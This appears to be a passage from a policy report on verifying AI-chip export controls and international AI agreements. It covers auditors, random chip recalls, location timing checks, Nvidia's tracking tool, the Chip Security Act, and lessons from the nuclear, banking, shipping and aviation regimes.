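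The same 840 visits a year would take up more than half of the total BIS now makes worldwide. Under the proposal, BIS would need six to 14 full-time staff to supervise the auditors, though Aarne and Grunewald call this estimate highly uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald confirm in their paper on verification that no such accreditation system exists yet.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Aarne and Grunewald would let importers choose their own auditors, and an importer that wants its chips has a strong incentive to choose a lenient one. The arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system, in which plants picked and paid their own auditors. BIS's power to approve inspection plans would help, but a plan can require a visit to a data centre without ensuring that the auditor inspects it thoroughly.

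The threat of losing accreditation would probably restrain a large inspection company with hundreds of clients, because a dishonest report for one client could lose it all the rest. It would do less to restrain a small firm that earned most of its income from one big importer. Aarne and Grunewald expect auditors to compete on efficiency, so they treat their cost estimate as an upper bound. Competition could produce better methods, but it could also shorten visits, because an importer with nothing to gain from a thorough inspection will tend to take the lowest bid.

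They also list manufacturers among the companies that could become auditors. A chipmaker knows how to test its own chips, but if Nvidia audited its customers, the audit would depend on the firm whose sales it was supposed to check.

BIS could fix much of this fairly cheaply by copying the Gujarat reforms, which would mean assigning the auditors, paying them centrally and repeating some of their visits as a check. Repeating one visit in 20 would take 42 inspections a year per million chips.

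An independent auditor can still be fooled. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on auditing export compliance programmes, notes that much of an auditor's evidence comes from people with their own interests. End-use certificates and letters of assurance, for example, are the buyer's statements about itself, and a smuggler will not disclose smuggling in them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors confirm the identity of everyone who accompanies them, look for tampered labels and check that the machines run. Inspectors can also verify a working chip's identity through a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, which is much better evidence than a label.

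Where travel is too expensive, the auditor could direct employees around a data centre over live video and tell them without warning which rack to open. Avellar and Grunewald consider this less effective than a visit, because the operator could stage the scene or use AI-generated video. Private auditors would have an advantage over BIS officers because they could enter under a contract with the data centre, while the officers usually need some cooperation from the host government.

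### Recalling chips at random

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would confirm that the chip was genuine and return it. The short deadline would make it hard for an owner to present a chip in Kuala Lumpur if it were actually in Shenzhen.

Random requests would not add much work for data centres, which already replace chips that fail. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, the operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a million chips would already need about 4,500 replacements a year, and 1,000 random requests would be added to that. BIS could also lend spare chips in the meantime.

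Random recalls would catch large diversions much more reliably than small ones. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of the million chips, 1,000 requests would include about ten of those, and the owners would find it very hard to explain all ten. If smugglers had taken 50, the chance of including even one would be about 5 percent.

BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, which it doesn't have. Building it would require resellers and foreign governments to report every resale. The inspection posts would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise counterfeit chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

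### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could also provide evidence of its location from its data centre. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every millisecond of a round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a genuine reply from a chip after five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It could not be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. The method therefore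 works best with landmarks close to the data centres.

Verifying a chip's location would not cost much. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip's software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Engineers have already made a basic version work on Nvidia's H100. The customer would not have to let anyone into the building or reveal what it was computing.

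Location verification can tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is closer than that to central Singapore. Like an inventory, the method also can't show who is using a chip over a network.

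Chips also can't reply until someone installs them and connects them to a network, and a smuggler could move them while they are still in their boxes. A register could narrow this gap by listing when each chip should first report, so that inspectors would visit if a report was long overdue. Avellar and Grunewald would likewise use signals for routine monitoring and keep inspections for high-risk exports or unexplained results.

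They warn that a capable operator could evade the timing check, and they propose adding landmarks near the riskiest countries and keeping a central register of where each chip should be. They still rate the check's effectiveness as "high", the same as on-site inspections. That seems generous for a method that can't detect chips in transit. The check would probably be more useful for making smuggling slower and more expensive than for proving to another government that no chips had gone missing.

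The reliability of the location readings also depends heavily on who runs the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chipmakers run them, which know their hardware best. But anyone who controls a landmark can affect its measurements, and a chipmaker might not want to learn that a good customer's chips were in Shenzhen, since it could then no longer lawfully service them. BIS or an independent body could run some of the landmarks and compare their results with the chipmaker's. Another state would have good reason to ask for this before relying on the readings.

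### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025 as an option for customers, monitors the condition of chips across data centres and can verify their identity and location. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Nvidia says the tool is free and covers more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is fewer than the 140,000 chips that Grunewald and Fist estimated smugglers took to China in 2024 alone.

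The announcement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date, did not list the chips it would cover and did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would see the data except during audits. The tool relies on signed self-reports, which Nvidia says work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, both newer than the H200.

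*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a November article in Tom's Hardware, relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. This would give Nvidia leverage over providers that bought their servers from other companies, because it could withdraw their partner status, but not over firms that never wanted to be partners.

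Nvidia also checks on chips at customers' sites after delivery, and says it will continue. It does not seem to publish how many visits it makes or how many chips it fails to find. Other governments would learn more from those two numbers than from the size of the monitored fleet.

The requirement may still work quite well with ordinary customers. International Computer Concepts is an American seller of Nvidia hardware with a hub in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive there, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new American rules were "vilifying an entire region" and delaying customers who had already passed screening. Location data could help these customers if BIS processed their licences faster in return, but BIS has not promised to do so.

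For now the requirement is still self-regulation, since no law forbids Nvidia to sell to a neocloud that declines.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar through the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would have required chipmakers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before exporting it. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would also make exporters report diverted chips.

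The later text gives the Commerce Department more choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether someone has diverted the chip, using techniques feasible when the bill becomes law.

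A mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, company statements, and signals a chip sends when it comes online. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without location signals. Choosing company statements would add little to what sellers already collect from their customers.

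Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice. That is a fair criticism, for the same reason that an auditor shouldn't work through a list in order, but Commerce could make the visits unpredictable in its own rules. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait. BIS wrote its remote access rule without a deadline from Congress, so it could presumably move faster here too, though the November rule did not have to wait for anyone to install software.

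The bill is close to passing. It is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders want to put in the annual defence authorisation act. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, supported the three measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

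Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed before leaders could add them. Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it seems that either method was still allowed after the negotiations.

If the bill passes in that form, Nvidia's tracking could change from a company policy into delegated enforcement. Much would depend on which mechanism Commerce accepts and who it allows to read the results. The agency that could not keep track of 642 checks would also have to handle reports on millions of chips.

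### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

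Foster's account is probably right that Nvidia can locate many of its chips, although he wants the bill to pass and his is the only account of these conversations. He is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he is better placed than most legislators to judge a technical answer. In 2025 he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia has since built a tool that does part of the job and said it would make some customers use it.

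A narrower version of the trade group's objection might still be right. Nvidia's ability to locate a cooperative customer's Blackwell chips doesn't show that every manufacturer can reliably locate every covered chip when the owner is trying to hide it. The bill requires only what is feasible and practicable, which answers much of this objection, but the industry could argue later that very little is feasible or practicable.

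Other companies have taken the opposite side. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* relays an NBC News report that six firms specialising in tracking sensitive shipments wrote in support of the bill. They said it would make American chip companies more competitive. The firms might also gain business if the bill passes.

When BIS relies on chipmakers to say what they can detect, it faces the problem Abbott and Levi-Faur describe, in which an intermediary knows more than its regulator. A chipmaker that understates its abilities may get a lighter duty. BIS could test a chipmaker's claim by buying some chips, placing them in several countries and asking independent engineers to find them.

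### Back doors, kill switches and spyware

Nvidia's other objection is about trust. In August 2025 its chief security officer said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor gives someone hidden access to a device, a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely, and spyware secretly passes on information about the device's owner. Nvidia argued that criminals and hostile states could find and use any such feature. It pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that let American officials unscramble messages. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it.

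China's internet regulator had just raised the same subject. At the end of July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chips sold to Chinese customers, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied the accusation, which Schneier (2025) covered in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Beijing has kept objecting to the legislation. In July 2026 it called the plan to put the three measures in the defence act a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

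Both objections partly reflect commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad without first reassuring each buyer, and China wants its companies to buy Huawei's chips. But even a buyer with no intention of smuggling could dislike a component that sends information to a foreign government.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill requires none of these features. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, says it "explicitly forbids" them. The provision it cites only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban because a chipmaker could still add such a feature voluntarily or under another law.

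A timing check can be much less intrusive than Nvidia's slogan suggests. The chip only has to sign a short message, and the owner can know exactly when it does. The check doesn't need to reveal the owner's data or be able to switch anything off. Nvidia could let outsiders examine the software, and it already offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project. But a customer also has to trust the chip's internal software, and a foreign government has few ways to confirm that an update contains only what the manufacturer says it does.

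Foster's plans show why buyers might expect more controls to follow. In 2025 he wanted chips that would not start without a proper licence. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. This would deter smuggling far more than location checks, since a stolen chip that didn't work would be worth little. It would also let the American government stop chips that a foreign company had bought lawfully, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur would have to trust every future administration not to use that power.

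## How nuclear, banking, shipping and aviation regimes count work done by private firms

Credit is the weight outsiders give a firm's compliance as evidence that its state is keeping a pledge. There is no agreed way to give credit for AI chips, but governments have faced the same problem for decades with uranium, bank accounts, ships and aircraft. In all four fields, private firms do much of the checking, and other states have had to work out how much credit to give it.

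### Nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It does this under agreements with those countries, and the template for the agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

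Paragraph 7 requires each state to run a national system that accounts for and controls its nuclear material. In many countries private companies own the reactors and fuel plants, so their staff do the weighing, sampling and record-keeping. The duty still falls on the government, whoever runs the plant. Iran's agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/214*, assigns it to "the Government of Iran".

The system divides a country's nuclear sites into areas and draws up a balance for each:

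material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 180, and finds 517 when it takes stock. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have stolen them, or the scales may be slightly off. The state's system therefore has to estimate its own measurement errors, and to investigate when one plant's record of a shipment differs from the receiving plant's.

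IAEA inspectors then check the state's findings. They can take their own measurements, watch plant staff draw samples, keep duplicates of those samples, test the instruments, and seal containers. But paragraph 31 requires the agency to make "full use" of the state's system and avoid needless duplication. So the state's work counts, and the company's work counts indirectly, but only alongside independent measurements.

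Under paragraph 81, one criterion for the amount of inspection is how effective the national system is, judged by how promptly it reports, how well its reports agree with the agency's own results, and how much material is missing. The criterion also includes the extent to which plant operators are "functionally independent" of the state's system. The wording is a little odd, since the obvious worry is that the system may depend on the operators, but either way the agency is looking for a separation between the company that holds the plutonium and the people who keep the national accounts. A state that just forwarded its operators' figures would do badly on this criterion.

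The agreement limits how much this judgement can matter. For a plant that handles plutonium, the most routine inspection the agency may do in a year is:

30 × √E person-days

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with 400 kilograms has a ceiling of 600 person-days, and one with 1,600 kilograms has a ceiling of 1,200. The ceiling never falls below 450 person-days for plants of this kind. Good national accounts can bring the actual effort well below the ceiling, though the agency must still make independent measurements.

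Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, but they may make some routine visits, chosen at random, without notice. BIS announces its visits abroad and has not made public any similar exception.

The rules on transferring nuclear material are stricter than any in the chip trade. When the material crosses a border, the exporting state stays responsible for it until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. A state must also give notice before it exports more than one kilogram of plutonium. It must add together smaller shipments to the same country within three months, so splitting an order into small parcels, as a developer might split its computing among four data centres, doesn't avoid the rule.

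A state can lose credit without proof that it cheated. Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board must first consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the state a chance to reassure it.

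Even good accounts of nuclear material are imprecise. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If it measures this to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency uses cameras, seals and the continuous presence of inspectors to partly make up for this uncertainty.

Iraq exposed a different weakness in 1991. Inspectors had been verifying the material Iraq declared while the country worked secretly on a bomb, partly in buildings they had no right to enter at a site they regularly visited. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA also now plans its inspections around each state as a whole. According to the IAEA (2014), this approach gives it no new rights, and checking nuclear accounts on site remains central. States that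 want to improve their national systems can request a peer review, which the IAEA has offered since 2004 (IAEA 2021).

### Banks and their supervisors

Governments are responsible for the laws that require banks to screen their customers and for the supervisors who enforce those laws. FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, sends officials from other countries to assess each government. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* describes two tests. One compares a country's laws with FATF's 40 Recommendations. The other measures how well the system works in practice by rating 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low.

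The two tests give very different results. Of the 120 countries that FATF (2022) had assessed by the end of 2021, 76 percent had satisfactory laws, but only 10 percent had effective supervision. Private firms did worse still, with 97 percent of countries rated low or moderate for how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. Big international banks generally understood their risks, but small financial firms, lawyers, accountants and estate agents mostly did not. A foreign government that judged the whole chip trade by Microsoft's compliance department would similarly overestimate how well small resellers comply.

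Those totals come from FATF's older method, which rated supervisors and private firms separately, so outsiders could see whether a weak system had lax firms, a lax government or both. FATF now rates firms and their supervisors together, with one rating for banks, other financial firms and crypto businesses, and another for lawyers, accountants and other non-financial businesses. There may be good reasons for this, since a bank's behaviour depends heavily on its supervisor. But with a single score, readers have to consult the text of an evaluation to distinguish the enforcer's performance from that of the state that checks it.

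In 2026, for example, Singapore was rated substantial on both combined outcomes, according to the local news site Mothership (2026). FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* praises the central bank's work to make financial firms understand their duties, but notes that it takes relatively few enforcement actions. This may be because firms are obeying the rules or because the supervisor is missing violations.

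Two other recent evaluations show why FATF keeps laws and results apart:

| Country, 2026 | Recommendations met, out of 40 | Outcomes rated high or substantial, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 38 | 3 |
| United States | 30 | 9 |

The Turkish results come from a finance ministry statement in Anadolu Agency's *FATF Değerlendirme Raporu ile ülkemizin gri liste riskinin bulunmadığı tescil edildi*, whose headline is that the country faces no risk of being put on FATF's "grey list". An outsider who read only the two countries' laws would have trusted Türkiye more than the United States, probably wrongly.

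FATF's evaluation of the United States appeared on 1 December, after assessors had visited the country in March (FATF, 2026). Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) gives a critical summary. The two weak outcomes, supervision of non-financial businesses and transparency about who owns companies, both received the lowest possible rating. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that FATF found the system otherwise "mature and highly capable". The ownership rating had also been low in FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), so ten years of outside criticism had not raised it.

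The government is to blame for much of the weakness in company ownership reporting. Its original rule was meant to cover about 32 million companies, but after the government exempted American companies, assessors expected about 11,667 foreign ones to report each year. Lawyers, accountants and the firms that set up companies also remain outside most of the rules. Consistent with this, Global Shell Games found it easy to locate American firms willing to form untraceable companies. Where Congress has given law firms no duty, FATF marks down the government instead. By the same standard, the United States would have scored poorly on cloud screening before November 2026, however carefully Microsoft or Amazon checked their customers.

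FATF's ratings also go out of date. In August, five months after the assessors' visit, the Treasury made the exemption permanent and said it would delete information that companies had already filed. About 15 million American companies had filed reports before the exemption. Pycraft notes that the evaluation mentions the August decision in a footnote, but the ratings describe the system in March. FATF has shortened the interval between evaluations from about ten years to six, but governments can change rules much faster than that.

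Countries that do well report back to FATF less often. Singapore moved to this lighter track in 2026, while the United States remains on the heavier one and has three years to complete a list of improvements. FATF may put countries with the worst problems on its grey list or on its blacklist, which currently contains Iran, North Korea and Burma. The U.S. Treasury reported in June that FATF had added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Namibia and Algeria. FATF removed four more countries in October, including Monaco, and American regulators told banks to consider the lists when reviewing their own procedures (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)).

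A bank in New York may therefore ask harder questions of a customer in Baghdad because FATF has lost confidence in Iraq's government. Honest customers face those questions too. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The true effect may be smaller, because the effect of the listing is hard to separate from that of the problems that led to it, but finance ministries plainly take the list seriously.

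### Ships and classification societies

The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, must make sure the ship is safe. Flag states such as Panama and Liberia have thousands of ships that rarely visit them. They delegate most inspections to classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, DNV and ClassNK, which began as a way for insurers to judge the condition of ships. A society's surveyor in Busan can examine a hull and issue a safety certificate on Panama's behalf.

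The shipowner usually chooses the classification society from those the flag state accepts, and pays it. The same arrangement worked badly in Gujarat before the experiment there. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, the flag state remains responsible and must "fully guarantee" that the inspection is complete and efficient, whoever does it.

The International Maritime Organization's Code for Recognized Organizations, in force since 2015, sets conditions for this delegation. A flag state must assess whether a classification society is competent, sign a written agreement that defines its tasks, and oversee its work. The society must run an audited quality system and may not certify equipment that it designed, built or owns. Shipowners still pay the societies under the code, and its detailed section on how states should supervise them is only guidance. Stricter European Union rules bar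 a recognised society from depending heavily on a single commercial client and let the European Commission fine a society or withdraw its recognition.

The leading societies also have an agreement about shipowners who switch between them. An owner who doesn't want to pay for repairs has a reason to look for a more lenient surveyor, so the new society must ask the old one which repairs are overdue, and the owner normally has to deal with them before the ship can transfer. Nvidia and its server builders could do something similar with blocked customers.

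Ships are unusual because they regularly travel to places where other governments can inspect them. Officials in Rotterdam can board a Panamanian ship, check its certificates, examine it more closely if something looks wrong, and detain it until the owner fixes any serious defects. Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada share their inspection results through an arrangement called the Paris Memorandum, which publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states.

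The lists depend on how many of a flag's ships the ports have detained over three years. The formula that the Paris group has long used takes a 7 percent detention rate as its benchmark and allows for chance. If inspectors have examined N of a flag's ships, then:

- black list: detentions above 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)
- white list: detentions below 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

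A flag with 1,000 inspections goes on the white list if it has 56 detentions or fewer, and on the black list if it has 84 or more. A flag with only 100 inspections needs two or fewer to make the white list, a much lower rate, and doesn't go on the black list until it reaches 12, because a small sample can look good or bad by luck. This is a sensible way to turn inspections into credit, and a government could apply it to chip audits if it had enough of them. With the handful of audits that most countries have probably had so far, every country would be on the grey list in between.

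Ports also record whether a classification society was to blame for a serious defect, for example because its surveyor had passed a badly corroded hull a few months earlier. The society's record then counts separately from the flag's. To qualify as low-risk, a ship needs a white-listed flag that has been through an international audit, a society with a good record, a well-performing operator and few defects of its own. The ship's risk rating determines how often it faces a routine inspection:

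| Risk rating | Interval between routine inspections |
|---|---|
| Low | 24 to 36 months |
| Standard | 10 to 12 months |
| High | 5 to 6 months |

A careful owner therefore saves money by choosing a strict classification society and a reputable flag, which offsets some of the temptation to choose lenient ones. This incentive is weaker for owners who avoid ports with good inspectors. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil avoid those ports, and some sail under fake registries.

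After a serious accident, a classification society's chance of paying for a bad survey depends a good deal on where the victims can sue. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker certified by the Italian society RINA, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts convicted RINA and the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. That same year, American judges dismissed Spain's case against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank in 2002.

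### Boeing and the foreign regulators

Every airliner needs a certificate for its design, normally from the country where the manufacturer is based. Other countries' regulators usually check a limited number of points and accept the rest, because repeating thousands of tests would be slow and expensive. For Boeing's aircraft, they rely on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, engineers employed by Boeing approve much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf.

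The 737 MAX went through this system between 2012 and 2017. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. European regulators accepted the aircraft soon after the FAA certified it in March 2017.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots had taken more than ten. According to a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes, several Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result, but nobody told the agency. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and the FAA staff who assessed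 its risks did not fully understand the change.

These engineers reported to a boss at Boeing while owing a duty to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they complained. The FAA had only about 45 people to oversee an organisation of roughly 1,500. In a 2021 settlement worth $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that its staff had also misled the officials who decided how much pilot training the MAX needed. Only $244 million of the settlement was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines.

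The software played a central part in two crashes. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators that had relied on the FAA's judgement for two years stopped doing so within about three days of the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still insisted it had no basis for doing so. The United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

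Foreign regulators then reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX themselves. Experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, joined the FAA and NASA in a technical review, which found in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS flight-control software to judge it properly. The European regulator, EASA, told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, examine parts of the design that Boeing had not changed, and wait until it understood both accidents before letting the aircraft fly again.

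The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so two months later with its own conditions. For instance, European pilots may disconnect an alarm that keeps sounding by mistake. Chinese airlines did not return the aircraft to regular service until January 2023. EASA also said it would examine Boeing's later models more closely, so the loss of trust extended beyond one faulty system to the FAA's other work.

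The FAA has been slow to trust Boeing again too. In November 2019 it took back the job of approving each newly built MAX for flight. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints to act on the agency's behalf, and limits what the agency may delegate before it has examined a new safety-critical feature. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the final flight approvals again, in alternate weeks.

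### Where AI chips differ

In all four fields, a government that delegates the work remains responsible for it. Other governments also have some evidence that neither the firm nor its state controls, such as a plutonium sample or rust on a ship's hull in Rotterdam, and they check more when that evidence is bad. Foreign aviation regulators had the least evidence of this kind before 2019 because they had agreed to rely so heavily on the FAA's work, and they discovered the problem only after people had died.

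Nuclear safeguards look like the closest model for chips. Chips are easier to account for in one way, because inspectors can count servers exactly, while some nuclear material sticks to the inside of pipes and is hard to measure. But the IAEA starts with a declared stock of material and tracks every change, whereas nobody has a complete register of who owns AI chips now. Uranium also has to be moved or processed further before it can become a bomb, but a data centre can break a limit on AI training without moving any chips. The template safeguards agreement binds only countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have separate, voluntary arrangements that largely let them choose the sites, so a treaty that copied the nuclear model would exempt the two countries whose AI pledges matter most.

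FATF's reviews work because nearly every jurisdiction takes part. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, and a country that does badly may find it harder to do business with foreign banks. No group of governments reviews controls on AI chips in this way. If one did, the United States would be both the main country under review and the one best able to punish the others by withholding chips. The system FATF reviews also lets a great deal of dirty money through every year. A country could be rated substantially effective and still miss thousands of offenders, which may be tolerable for money laundering but not for a ban on very large training runs, where a single violation might defeat the ban's purpose.

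Port officials can inspect foreign ships because the ships come to their ports. Data centres don't move, so foreign officials can inspect one in Virginia or Guizhou only if its government lets them in. The proposal to recall randomly chosen chips to American embassies would imitate a port inspection. It would help the United States check the customers it exports to, but it wouldn't help Malaysia or France find out whether the United States was keeping a promise about data centres on its own soil.

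Aviation regulators can keep aircraft they consider unsafe out of their own airspace. EASA needed no one's permission to ground the 737 MAX in Europe, but a European government can't shut down a training run in Texas because it no longer trusts the provider's reports. Crashes are also easier to detect than chip smuggling. They leave wreckage and flight recorders and make the news within hours, while a smuggled server works normally in its new location and its buyer has no reason to complain.

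## How far a firm's compliance should count toward a state's pledge

A cloud provider may report that none of its customers broke a limit on AI training, but a foreign government wants to know whether a whole country is keeping its pledge. To get from the company to the country, it needs an argument like this:

1. The firm can see the forbidden activity and stop it.
2. The firm has a good enough reason to stop it.
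3. If the firm failed, its government would find out and punish it.
4. Outsiders can confirm all of this without taking the government's word for it.
5. Therefore outsiders should count the firm's compliance as the state's.

### Activity outside the firm's sight

The argument for counting a firm's compliance toward a state's pledge assumes that the forbidden activity happens where the firm can see it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding hidden chips. A cloud provider can do the first job at its own sites, and a chipmaker can help with the second. Neither can do much about the third, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be the first to become impossible as violations require less computing.

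Many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Epoch found the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

Baker and colleagues point out that a system for verifying an agreement is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely. If cloud providers catch 95 percent of violations on their own machines but a hidden data centre has only a 20 percent chance of discovery, a well-informed cheat will build the hidden data centre. Raising the providers' success rate to 99 percent would then make no difference.

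The best reply is that foreign governments can look for hidden data centres themselves. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 7,000 to 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites therefore help with a ban on the very largest training runs, but much less with a limit of 10²⁵ operations, which 7,000 H100s running at a realistic speed would reach in about six weeks.

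### When the government is the one cheating

Fines and prison sentences give firms a reason to enforce the rules, but the government that imposes them is the same one whose pledge is in doubt. A government that decided to break its pledge could stop punishing firms for helping. The firm would lose its reason to refuse customers just as the government lost interest in catching violations, so the second and third claims would fail together.

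This is a bigger worry for a treaty between rivals than for ordinary regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the main threat is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Firms may be willing to help it. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby harder against limits on development as they grow richer and more powerful, and some of those companies rent out computing power.

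However, a government can't easily cheat through a large company without many employees finding out. If 50 employees knew about a secret training run and each had a 2 percent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would tell is about 64 percent. With five employees, it is about 10 percent. These figures are very rough because real employees influence one another. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work the closest to being ready of their six main ways to verify an agreement.

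A whistleblower also needs protection from the government that is cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the nuclear safeguards agreements provide this protection. Employees are therefore a better check on secret cheating at a global company with staff in many countries than at a small military laboratory.

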